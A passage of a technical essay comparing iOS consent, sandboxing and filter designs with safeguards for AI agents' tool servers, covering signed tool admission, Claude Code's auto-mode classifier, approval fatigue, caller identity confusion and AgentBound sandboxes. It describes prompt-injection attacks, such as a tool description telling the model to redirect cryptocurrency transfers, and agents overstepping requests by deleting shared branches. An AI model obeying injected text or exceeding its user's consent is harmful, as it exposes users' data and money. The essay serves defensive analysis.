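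The host may give the user little chance to notice that a tool has changed. Li and Gao studied the hosts Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. Depending on the host, restarting it, changing its configuration or switching a server off and on retrieves the server's latest tool descriptions. Some displays show only a server's name and connection status, so the user would not see a changed description there. The hosts ask the user to confirm each call by default, but in their auto-run mode a changed tool can run without anyone looking at it.

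Removing a tool can fail too. Li and Gao found that a model could request a removed tool that still appeared in the conversation's history, and that the host would then try to call it. They tested each host with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Claude Desktop, which supported only the Claude model, and ran each experiment five times per pairing of host and model. The models are now old, but the fault is in the host, which should check every request against its current list of tools. The experiments show that the problem can occur, but Li and Gao do not offer them as an estimate of how often it does.

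### Attested admission

A host could instead require proof that someone it trusts has approved a server, and then limit the server to certain tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system, which works on top of MCP without changing the protocol's messages. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the product, which began as a way for its agent to use Google's tool servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without exposing every tool they offered.

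The full procedure has five steps:

1. The organisation running the host chooses whose approval it will accept. It stores their public keys in a list called the trust root, along with the highest level of sensitive data for which each signer may vouch. In strict mode, the host locks this list at startup, so that nothing can add a signer while the agent is running.
2. The server's operator publishes a signed clearance at a fixed web address. This short document names the server, its publisher, its version and the level of data it may handle. It can also list the web hosts from which the server may operate.
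3. Before using the server, the host fetches the clearance and checks it. The signer must be in the trust root, with a key that has not expired and permission to vouch for the stated level. The signature must match the document, the level must be high enough for the task, and the server must be at a permitted host if the clearance lists any.
4. The host consults its own closed list of tools for that server. It refuses any tool that is not on the list, whatever the server advertises or the model requests. It repeats the clearance check at each call.
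5. The host records every decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

Each level has a numerical rank. In the default scheme, "public" is 0, "internal" is 1 and "confidential" is 2, with three levels above them. A server with clearance *s* may handle a task that requires level *r* only if rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*), so an "internal" server cannot receive confidential data. Its operator cannot raise the clearance by writing "confidential" in the document, because the change would invalidate the signature. A signer authorized only up to "internal" could not approve the higher level either.

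A failed clearance check stops the connection in strict mode but only produces a warning in open mode, where the host can choose to continue. An auditor therefore needs to know which mode is running.

The closed tool list resembles Apple's entitlement allowlist, since both set an upper limit that the developer cannot raise. The signatures differ more, because Apple's signing system covers the app's code, while a clearance covers a description of the server. The description includes a version number, but nothing in it ties that number to the program that is running. The trust root also lets each organisation choose whom to trust, whereas on iOS the authority is always Apple.

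Metere tested the system against attacks generated by a small language model. The model produced 27,025 distinct tool names meant to get past the list, for instance by adding invisible characters or a second command, and 14,378 forged clearances. The host rejected them all. This is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but the large numbers add less than they seem to. The host accepts only exact matches to listed names, and the model had no key to sign a forgery, so more attempts of the same kind had little chance of success. A smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, was more informative because it exposed a flaw that let an attacker reuse a valid clearance from a different web host. Metere then added the check on permitted hosts.

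The Google example tests Enclawed's tool list, but not the signed clearance that would let an organisation admit an unfamiliar server. Google publishes no such clearance, so Enclawed's host skips that check and relies on a manifest that Enclawed has signed for its own connecting software. In a live test with Gmail, the host allowed a listed tool and refused an unlisted one before contacting Google. Metere acknowledges that public tool servers do not yet publish clearances, and wants MCP to adopt a standard format so that their operators have a reason to.

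A server with a valid clearance can still misuse the tools on its list. The system does not inspect data passing through an approved connection or prevent prompt injection. If the list includes `search_threads` and `create_draft`, a malicious email could cause the agent to find private messages and copy them into a draft. Withdrawing trust is also slow, because a signer's key can expire but the clearance has no expiry date, and the host cannot check online whether someone has stolen a key.

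The system cannot detect changes after approval either. Repeating the clearance check at each call does not help if the document has not changed. Metere proposes a separate monitor that records each tool's definition when the host first sees it and compares later versions with that record. This could catch a tool that starts asking for a home address, but not an email server whose operator starts secretly copying every search result to another company, because the clearance, the tool list and the definitions would all stay the same.

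## Asking the user, parent or administrator for consent

Even after a developer's software is approved, someone with authority over the device or account has to agree to its use, since a particular person may not want it on their phone or connected to their accounts. On iOS, that person may be the phone's owner, a parent or an organisation's administrator, depending on the type of provider.

### Who can consent on iOS

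When a VPN app first tries to save its configuration, iOS asks the user to tap Allow or Don't Allow. VyprVPN's *What is the Add Configuration notification I am receiving on iOS* quotes the prompt's warning that all network activity on the iPhone "may be filtered or monitored when using VPN". NordVPN's *Why does iOS say my VPN might be filtering my traffic?* says that apps cannot change this message. Apple's *VPNs & Privacy* adds that a VPN company may also be able to modify what the user does online, which the prompt does not mention. If the user refuses, the app can ask again, and Proton VPN does so each time the user tries to connect.

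A parent must approve a content filter for a child's phone on an authentication sheet that iOS displays on that phone. Apple's *Family Controls* explains that the child then cannot delete the app or sign out of iCloud. However, a developer reports in *Able to delete the app without parent iCloud account* that iOS sometimes deleted such an app without asking for the parent's credentials. iOS asks for approval only once, but Apple's *AuthorizationCenter* notes that a parent can change the decision in Settings and that the app's status may change when the child moves to an adult account.

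An administrator sets up a filter remotely, and the employee or pupil who carries the phone sees a notice but isn't asked for consent. The organisation installs the filter app through its device management system, and on a supervised device the administrator can prevent the user from deleting it, according to Apple. The notice is a line at the top of Settings that names the organisation that supervises and manages the phone. 9to5Mac (2021) quoted a version that told users the organisation could monitor their internet traffic and locate the device, but the version Apple now quotes mentions neither.

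| Who consents | What they see first | What stays visible | Where to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, for a VPN | A fixed warning from iOS | A VPN badge, and the configuration in Settings | Settings, or the VPN app |
| A parent, for a filter on a child's phone | An authentication sheet on that phone | The app, which the child should be unable to delete | Settings, with the parent's approval |
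| An administrator, for a supervised phone | The device management system | The supervision notice and any installed profiles | The device management system |

### Why an adult cannot approve a content filter alone

An adult cannot approve a device-wide content filter on their own unmanaged phone. The developer of the gambling blocker found that iOS shows the permission prompt only when the app is installed directly from Xcode.

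Apple has said little about its reasons. In *Implementing a network filter for iOS*, a developer asked why filters needed supervised devices, and Matt Eaton, an Apple support engineer, restated the rule. In a February 2025 thread on the Apple Developer Forums, another developer quoted a reply, apparently from an Apple engineer, that described the limits as "an expression of a privacy policy". When asked to explain the policy, the engineer seems to have said they could not.

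In the talk *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension*, Apple engineer Dos Santos (2025) attributed the URL filter's availability on unmanaged phones to its strong privacy protection. The URL filter's developer never sees the traffic, whereas a content filter's code examines it. Apple may therefore think that one tap from the owner is too little protection against code that inspects all traffic. But the same reasoning would rule out packet tunnels, which any owner can approve.

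The developer in the February 2025 thread made three objections:

- Apps in the App Store already block sites by sending traffic or DNS lookups to a company's server, where the company can track them. A filter that ran on the phone would reveal less.
- Apple trusts parents to judge a filter for their children but not for themselves.
- Apple allows the same kind of filter on unmanaged Macs.

The first objection is the most serious, because the rule can leave people with less privacy than they would have with the filter it forbids. Apple could answer the second objection by arguing that requiring another person's approval makes it harder to trick someone into installing spyware, but it doesn't seem to have done so, and a dishonest VPN app could use the same trick. Relying on parental approval also excludes some families. A developer on the Apple Developer Forums said that many of their customers'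 children have iPhones but the parents do not, so the parents cannot give the approval that iOS requires.

An adult can become the administrator of their own phone. 9to5Mac explains that the owner of a phone bought in a shop can supervise it with a program called Apple Configurator, but Apple warns that this erases the phone. Few people who want to block gambling sites are likely to erase their phone to do it.

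### Consent to actions nobody has chosen yet

Consent to a VPN covers one continuing function, which is carrying the owner's traffic to the company's server. The owner doesn't know which sites they will visit next month, but they can know what the app will do with the traffic. If the company is honest, the owner's consent will still match what the app does next month.

An agent's user has to consent before anyone knows what the agent will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's own incident log. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.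 Both users had asked for something, but neither had agreed to the particular action. (Siri's confirmations, which come before individual actions, are a closer parallel than the VPN prompt.)

Designers can ask for consent at different times, or leave the decision to software:

| Method | What the person approves | When |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth consent screen | A program's use of the listed scopes | Once, when connecting an account |
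| Approval of each call | One action and its inputs | Just before the action |
| Standing allow-list | Every future call that matches a pattern | Once, in advance |
| Administrator policy | What an organisation's agents may do, and which of the other methods apply | In advance, for everyone |
| Classifier | Usually nothing, because a second model decides | Before each action it checks |

The OAuth consent screen is the most similar of these to the VPN prompt. The user normally sees it once, and the service that holds the data writes the text, so the agent cannot soften the wording. But the screen lists scopes, and a scope such as "read and write issues" covers thousands of possible actions.

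Approving each call is more precise, but it interrupts people, who then write standing rules to stop the interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line program had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed any Python or similar program, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

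An administrator can limit these choices. Claude Code lets an organisation set everyone's default mode, turn off automated approval, and block certain actions even when an employee asks for them. This resembles supervision on iOS, except that the administrator is restricting an agent without knowing what it will do next.

### How often people approve prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at 93%. Judging whether users are careless requires knowing what share of harmful prompts they refuse, because even careful users can have a high overall approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

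Suppose an agent shows its user *n* prompts a day, a fraction *h* of them are harmful, and the user refuses a fraction *r* of the harmful ones. The user then approves *n* × *h* × (1 − *r*) harmful actions a day. If, for illustration, there are 100 prompts a day, one in 1,000 is harmful and the user refuses 60% of those, this is 100 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.04, so even a fairly careful user can approve a harmful action about every 25 days.

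Real reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

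The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with its own classifier. Even so, 13.6% is so low that ordinary users could be several times more careful and still miss many dangerous commands.

People seem to pay more attention when a prompt asks about something larger. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections presumably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than concern about danger, but they do suggest that people read the plans. Designers could therefore ask fewer, broader questions and leave routine actions to fixed rules.

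### Letting a classifier decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated approval the default in Claude Code for subscribers to its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise make. In the original design, as Anthropic described it, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without a check, while the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

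The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations, so a malicious web page cannot give it instructions directly and the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage decides whether to allow an action and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at greater length about anything the first has flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

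Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, a few more or fewer misses would change that rate considerably.

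In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, but it still has to infer whether a vague request covers an action the user never mentioned.

For the August release, Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that it had shown the testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Putting the measured rates into the earlier example, with 100 actions a day and one in 1,000 harmful, gives a sense of scale:

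| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | One passes about every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 days |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 11 days |
| All testers | 13.6% | 12 days |
| The illustrative user | 60% | 25 days |
| Classifier, on the 52 real cases | 83% | 59 days |
| Classifier, on the testers' commands | 89% | 91 days |

By this measure, a tired reviewer is barely better than no reviewer. But the rates come from different sets of actions, so the table cannot be used to predict how often a particular user would be harmed.

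Anthropic's other evidence also favours the classifier, though less clearly. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the company's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% without such a safeguard, so the classifier can explain little of this result.

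Auto mode can perform much worse when requests are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the early auto mode, used scenarios in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives auto mode's miss rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases. The rate was high partly because the agent could make risky changes by editing project files, which the classifier didn't check. An auditor should ask which actions skip the classifier, as well as how often it errs on the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

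### When one caller uses another's approval

Even a careful decision gives little protection if the tool server does not keep track of which agent it was for. Huang, Dai and colleagues call this problem caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026). A user authorises a server while working with one agent, and the server stores the authorisation. Another agent or program then calls the same server, which carries out the request without checking who sent it.

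One example is a server for Slack, the workplace messaging service. It signs in once, at startup, with a powerful access token. Any program that can reach the server can then read or post messages without having the token. Slack receives valid credentials, so it cannot detect that the request came from an unauthorized program.

Huang and colleagues built a program to look for this fault in the code of 6,137 MCP servers. The program finds the point where a tool call starts to run, follows the code to any sensitive operation, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If the code contains a check whose effect is unclear, the program calls the tool to see whether the operation succeeds.

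The program classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Not all of these reuse an earlier approval, because 1,279 have tools with no authorisation check. Another 242 have tools that check once and store the result, and 1,639 have tools that check while running but rely on shared memory or incomplete checks. Some servers fall into more than one group. The program classed 34.8% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars as secure, compared with 48.1% of those with the fewest stars.

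Huang and colleagues examined public code and ran their tests on their own machines, so the study doesn't show how many of these servers a stranger could reach. An attacker needs some way to send the server a request, and a server that accepts messages only from the host that started it is much less exposed than one listening on a network.

iOS also remembers approvals, but it records which app each one is for. Once a parent has authorised an app, it can check its status without another prompt, but the approval doesn't extend to other apps. A VPN does serve every app on the phone, but that is the function the owner agreed to. Someone who connects an agent to Slack has not agreed to let every other program use the connection.

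Huang and colleagues attribute the fault to individual servers, not to the MCP specification, which does not define how a server should limit a stored authorisation. They recommend that a server create a separate session for each connection, tie it to the caller's identity and access token, and check every tool call against that session. OAuth alone is not enough, because a valid token doesn't show which program is using the server. Their sample code compares a name supplied by the caller with a stored one. A real server would need stronger proof of identity, since an attacker could supply the same name.

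## Confining a plugin that reads private data

Consent doesn't stop a plugin's developer from misusing the data the plugin receives. A platform can prevent some misuse by running the plugin where it cannot pass data on, or by never giving it the data. Apple uses the first method in the iOS content filter and the second in the URL filter.

### The two halves of a content filter

An iOS content filter has two extensions, as Apple's *NEFilterProvider* explains. The data provider examines traffic and decides whether to allow it. Its sandbox, a set of limits that iOS enforces on running code, blocks network access, writing to disk and communication with other processes. The control provider can download and save filtering rules but cannot read the traffic's contents.

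Suppose a pupil with a school's supervised iPhone opens a page on a site that the filter's rules do not yet cover. Going by Apple's *NEFilterDataProvider*, this is what happens:

1. The browser opens a connection, and iOS gives the data provider an object, called a flow, that represents it.
2. The data provider can allow or block the flow immediately, or ask iOS for more of the data travelling in either direction.
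3. In this case it reports that it needs more rules, and iOS asks the control provider to update them.
4. The control provider downloads rules from the developer's server and saves them in a folder that the data provider can read but cannot write to.
5. The data provider applies the new rules and allows or blocks the flow.
6. If it blocks the page, the browser shows a notice, which can include a link for requesting access.

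The data provider receives rules and returns a verdict to iOS, which already handles the traffic, so the developer gains no copy of it. Requests for more rules could still leak a little information, though far less than a browsing history. In principle, a malicious data provider could request rules only when someone visited a certain site, and the download would then alert the developer to the visit.

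The split also rules out some honest products. A developer called ben wanted to observe an iPhone's traffic for security auditing, and reported in *Can't create outbound TCP connection from NEFilterDataProvider* that the data provider could not open its own connections. Quinn replied that Apple had designed the split specifically to prevent this, because a content filter is for filtering, not monitoring. He had no alternative to suggest.

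ben had already deployed a similar product on the Mac, where Apple's limits on filter providers are less strict. An auditor who has established that a company's iOS filter cannot export traffic should therefore not assume the same of its Mac version.

Encryption limits what the data provider can do with its access. Dos Santos explains that, for a typical encrypted web request, a content filter can base its decision on details such as the site's name but not on the page's full address. It may have to block a whole site to block one page.

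### How the URL filter hides addresses from its developer

The URL filter uses the full address, but the developer's code does not run while iOS checks it. The developer supplies a list of addresses to block in two forms: a compact summary that iOS keeps on the phone, and a full database on the developer's server. Four technologies keep the user's browsing private:

| Technology | What it does | What it hides |
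|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | Rules out most addresses on the phone | Those addresses never leave the phone |
| Private information retrieval (PIR) | Looks up the remaining addresses on the developer's server | The address and the answer, from the developer |
| Privacy Pass | Proves that the phone may use the server | Which user is asking, from the developer |
| Oblivious HTTP relay | Carries the request to the developer | The phone's IP address, from the developer, and the request's contents, from Apple |

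The **Bloom filter** is a row of bits that all start at 0. The developer runs each listed address through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn text into a number, and sets the bit at each resulting position to 1. To check an address, iOS computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the address is not on the list and the page loads. If all are 1, the address may be on the list, or other addresses may have set the same bits.

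With *n* addresses, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the chance that an unlisted address matches the filter is about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*. For 1 million addresses, 10 bits per address and 7 hash functions, this is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or about 0.8%. The filter takes up 1.25 megabytes.

iOS tests shorter versions of each address as well as the full one, so that a single entry can block a whole site or folder. Apple's *NEURLFilterManager* gives an example with a subdomain, three levels of folders, a query and a fragment, which iOS turns into 48 strings. For an unlisted address, each string has about an 8 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match, which would require a remote lookup. If these matches are independent, the chance of at least one among the 48 strings is 1 − (1 − 0.0082)^48, or about a third.

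A larger Bloom filter would solve most of this. The table compares the original filter with a 2.25-megabyte one that uses 18 bits per address and 12 hash functions. The four strings for a home page follow the pattern of Apple's example.

| Unlisted address | Strings tested | Requests needing a lookup, 10 bits | Requests needing a lookup, 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single string | 1 | 0.8% | 0.02% |
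| A site's home page | 4 | 3% | 0.07% |
| Apple's long example | 48 | 33% | 0.8% |

Developers can choose which parts of an address iOS includes in the strings. iOS also caches lookups, so repeated visits may need fewer of them.

**Private information retrieval.** PIR lets the phone look something up without revealing what it wants. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a simplified version, a server holds four entries and the phone wants the third. The phone sends encrypted versions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each entry by the matching number and adds the results:

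0 × *x*₁ + 0 × *x*₂ + 1 × *x*₃ + 0 × *x*₄ = *x*₃

The result is still encrypted, and only the phone has the key. The server does the same work on every entry, so its operator cannot tell which one the phone looked up.

This privacy requires extra data and time. Andrey Meshkov, a co-founder of the ad-blocking company AdGuard, examined Apple's version as a prospective user. In *Apple's attempt at system-wide filtering API*, he puts a query at around 30 kilobytes and says a lookup may take over 100 milliseconds even in ideal conditions. With the smaller Bloom filter above, a page that loaded 100 addresses as long as Apple's example would produce about 39 accidental matches. If each needed its own query, the phone would send more than a megabyte to check them.

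Larger databases take longer to search, so Apple lets developers divide them into parts called shards. The phone works out which shard would contain an address and includes the shard's number in its request. If a shard contained only one address, that number would reveal the address. Meshkov suggests that Apple set a minimum shard size.

The developer needs to know that a request comes from an authorised device, but an ordinary login would identify the user. With Privacy Pass, the phone identifies itself once, receives a batch of tokens and uses them for later lookups. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing their final form, so it should not be able to recognise them later.

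Usually, one organisation issues the tokens and another accepts them. In Apple's system the developer does both, and Meshkov warns that this could let the developer link tokens to users. He doesn't describe an attack, but a dishonest issuer could perhaps sign each user's tokens with a different key, unless the phone checked that everyone received the same one.

The phone hides its IP address from the developer by sending each request through a relay that Apple runs. Apple can see which IP address sent the request but not its contents, which the phone encrypts for the developer's gateway. The gateway receives the request without the IP address, and the address the phone is looking up stays encrypted there too.

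### What the URL filter gives up

iOS runs the check automatically only for apps that fetch pages through WebKit (Apple's browser engine) or URLSession (Apple's standard programming interface for web requests). Other apps, including browsers with their own networking code, are covered only if they request a verdict from iOS and obey it. Apple's *URL filters* describes this check as voluntary.

Developers choose what iOS does if an address matches the Bloom filter but the phone can't reach the server for the lookup. A filter that "fails open" lets the page load, and one that "fails closed" blocks it, as a developer explains in *URL Filters not activating on iOS 27 beta*. With the smaller Bloom filter, failing closed during an outage could block about a third of harmless requests for long addresses.

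The filter's privacy also makes it less useful to security companies. In text/plain's *First Look* (2025), Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, lists what they lose. They cannot use lookups to discover new malicious pages or to decide which busy pages to examine first. They also cannot find out which device tried to open a dangerous page, so a company's security staff would not know whose computer to inspect. The server can only answer yes or no, so the filter cannot warn users and let them continue.

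Lawrence argues that a stolen password or malware that copies someone's files violates their privacy more than a security company knowing which web addresses they visit. That objection is reasonable from a business whose employees have agreed to monitoring, but less persuasive for a private customer, who can't easily check what the company does with a browsing history. Lawrence himself would choose the URL filter for parental controls on his child's Mac.

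Apple has since made some concessions. Developers can now control how iOS divides up an address, and can receive reports of blocked addresses from supervised devices. Quinn told a developer in June 2025, in *Questions about URL Filter capabilities*, that any reporting feature would have to protect consumers' privacy or be limited to devices under an organisation's control. The restriction of reports to supervised devices fits that requirement.

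When Meshkov wrote in late 2025, users also could not unblock an individual site, and each app could supply only one list. The phone's Bloom filter could update no more than once every 45 minutes. An address missing from the filter loads without a lookup, even if the developer has already added it to the server's database. Meshkov considered the 45-minute interval quite good for an ad blocker, while Lawrence counted it as a weakness for security software.

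Despite these limits, developers have used the filter. Manual do Usuário's *Wipr 2 expands Safari ad blocking to all other apps* describes an ad blocker that uses it instead of the "fake VPN" that older blockers rely on. The filter works alongside iCloud Private Relay, Apple's service for hiding IP addresses, which a fake VPN would break.

### Memory limits on providers

iOS also limits how much memory a provider can use. Apple does not publish official figures, but Quinn measured them on a recent phone with iOS 16 and posted them in *What is the memory limit for a network extension?*. The iOS 15 figures come from a developer's question in *What is the memory limit for a network extension iOS 17*.

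| Provider | iOS 15 (MiB) | iOS 16 (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Packet tunnel | 50 | 50 |
| Content filter, data provider | 6 | 50 |
| Content filter, control provider | 12 | 50 |
| App proxy | 15 | 15 |
| DNS proxy | 15 | 15 |
| App push provider | 24 | 24 |

The limits appeared unchanged in iOS 26, although Quinn warns that older phones may have lower limits and that Apple may change them. One developer called a 50 MiB limit ridiculous on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, but Quinn pointed out that iOS 26 also runs on much older phones.

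These limits protect the phone's performance more than the user's privacy, but they also affect which designs are practical. A list of 1 million addresses averaging 50 characters would alone fill almost all of a data provider's 50 MiB. The Bloom filter in the example above summarises the same list in 1.25 megabytes.

### AgentBound's permission manifests

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to restrict local tool servers without changing the servers' code. It uses a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access a server needs. A component called AgentBox runs the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, and blocks any access not listed in the manifest.

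The list of permissions a manifest could contain began with 16 uses of agents from 11 papers, which were matched to Android's app permissions. The list was then compared with the privacy controls on macOS, and permissions that made little sense for desktop agents were removed or merged. The final list includes reading files, writing files, running commands, connecting to the network and using the camera.

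In the documentation task, the file server's manifest lists reading and writing, and the web server's manifest lists network access. When the agent starts, the user narrows these permissions to the source code folder, the README file and one documentation site. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBox stops the run. The manifest therefore sets an upper limit on access, as Apple's entitlement allowlist does, but no platform owner like Apple has to approve it.

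AgentBox makes only the chosen files available inside the container. It installs the server's software first, then looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites and blocks all other connections. Packages can run code while they install, so a malicious one could connect elsewhere before the block is in place. Blocking by IP address also cannot allow one site while excluding another that shares its address.

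Few developers would want to write manifests for existing servers by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 of the most popular servers. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and produced five drafts, which GPT-5 combined into one. The researchers checked the results in two ways.

The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, most of whom did not reply. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is the 17 acceptances out of 21 final decisions, so a few more replies could have changed it considerably.

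Second, two of the researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 permissions (17 per server), or 96.4%. Most servers need only a few permissions, so even an empty manifest would probably have matched on about 80%. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests were entirely correct.

The models left out 23 permissions that the researchers had included and added six that they had not. An omission may stop a server from working until someone corrects the manifest, while an unnecessary permission gives a malicious server more access. Most of the errors were therefore the safer kind, although users who get tired of broken tools may start approving too many permissions.

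### Which attacks AgentBox stopped

Bühler and colleagues built a server that tried to steal a private SSH key, which people use to log in to other computers. They then tested four malicious or vulnerable servers from a public collection.

| Attack | Result with AgentBox |
|---|---|
| Stealing an SSH key, with only the network blocked | The server read the key but could not send it |
| Stealing an SSH key, with the file blocked too | The server could not read the key |
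| A Google Maps server that switches to an attacker's address | Blocked |
| A weather server that switches addresses in a similar way | Blocked |
| A clock tool whose description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Not blocked |
| A WeChat server with a database injection flaw | Not blocked |

In another test, AgentBox stopped the attacks on six of ten vulnerable servers from a public security challenge and failed to stop the attacks on three. The tenth server combined several attacks, and AgentBox could stop only some of them.

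AgentBox missed attacks that stayed within the permissions the user had granted. The clock tool's attack worked through another server that was allowed to transfer money, so the container had no rule to enforce. Preventing this kind of attack would require limits on the agent itself.

The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for these tests, and one of them approved the permissions. The results show that AgentBox can enforce a well-chosen set of permissions. A user who grants access to a whole home folder to avoid further questions would get much less protection.

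AgentBox added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. A user waiting for a language model would be unlikely to notice these delays.

### Sandboxes in current coding agents

Several companies now offer sandboxes for coding agents, but many of these confine the commands the agent runs and leave tool servers outside the sandbox. In October 2025, Anthropic explained why its sandbox for Claude Code limits both file and network access. If a prompt injection takes control of the agent, the file limits stop it from changing sensitive system files, and the network limits stop it from leaking information.

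Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's current documentation, local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages also run outside it, although permission rules apply to them. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

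Claude Code can run commands unsandboxed even when the user has turned the sandbox on. It does this if a required component is missing, unless the user has told it to stop instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, subject to the usual approval rules. Both behaviours let work continue, and an administrator can turn both off. An auditor should check those two settings as well as the main switch.

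Microsoft's code editor VS Code can sandbox individual tool servers, which brings it closer to AgentBound. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* lists rules for which files a server may write to, which it may not read and which internet domains it may contact. The feature works only on macOS and Linux, and the user must enable it for each server. The user can block a server from reading specific locations but cannot limit it to reading a chosen folder, so the user apparently has to think of each private location in advance.

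When this sandbox is on, VS Code approves the server's tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. That makes sense for a tool that formats text, but it is riskier for one that can contact an email service, because sending a message to the wrong person breaks no file or network rule. The sandbox still limits where the tool can act, but without a confirmation, no one can judge what it is about to do there.

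Other defaults also favour convenience. *Configuring local sandbox settings* says that GitHub's Copilot app allows connections to the internet and the local network unless the user turns them off. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that local tool servers run on the user's computer, outside Docker's agent sandbox, and can reach that computer's files and network. The sandbox may therefore block an action by the agent but not the same action by a tool server that the agent calls.

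Keeping passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox is often easier than guarding them inside it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. The URL filter similarly keeps browsing histories away from the developer's code.

### Could an agent's tools read without sending?

Apple divides a content filter into one part that reads private data but cannot send it and another that uses the network but cannot read that data. None of these products divides a tool this way, but users can set up something similar. In VS Code, for example, they could sandbox a file-reading server and permit it no domains. AgentBound's test with a blocked network used the same arrangement, and the SSH key stayed on the computer.

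The result would still be weaker than Apple's design, because a tool server returns text to the model, which can pass it to a tool with network access. On iOS, a data provider returns a verdict to Apple's own code, which does not need to forward anything.

A closer copy of the content filter would also limit what the reading tool could return. For example, a tool that sorted private documents into 16 fixed categories would return at most 4 bits of information per document. A malicious version could still leak a 256-bit key through its choice of categories, but it would need at least 64 documents, and many of them would be obviously misfiled. A tool that returned a free-text summary could leak the key in one call.

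The separation would suit tools that work entirely on the user's computer, such as file converters and code formatters. According to the generated manifests, about 17% of the 296 popular servers need no outgoing network access, so a user could block that access without losing any functionality.

It would be much harder to apply to the rest. In the same manifests, 83.1% of servers need the network and 74.1% need to read files. These shares add up to 157.2%, so at least 57.2% of servers must need both. Some of these may read only their own settings or contact only one trusted service, so the figure does not measure how many are dangerous. Still, a rule against combining network access with file reading would break most popular servers as they now stand.

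Some of the most useful plugins could not work under such a rule. An email tool has to send what the user has written, a backup tool has to copy private files elsewhere, and an online translator has to receive the text it translates. The rule would also exclude every remote tool server that works with private data, because the data leaves the computer as soon as the host calls the server.

Tools that only look things up have more options. A plugin that checked the links in a user's email against a list of dangerous sites could work like the URL filter, with the host doing the matching and the developer supplying the list. Dos Santos notes that Apple also uses PIR to look up incoming callers' numbers. The method suits exact matches in a prepared database. It would not help with a request such as "find a hotel near my next meeting", where an outside service has to use the private details.

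Developers could split other tools the way Apple does. A security scanner could have one part that downloads a list of known flaws and another, without network access, that compares the list with a company's private code. The second part could return only the identifiers of the flaws it finds and their line numbers. The first part would have to download the whole list, because requesting only the entries for components the company uses would reveal something about the code.

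## Confining an agent that has read untrusted text

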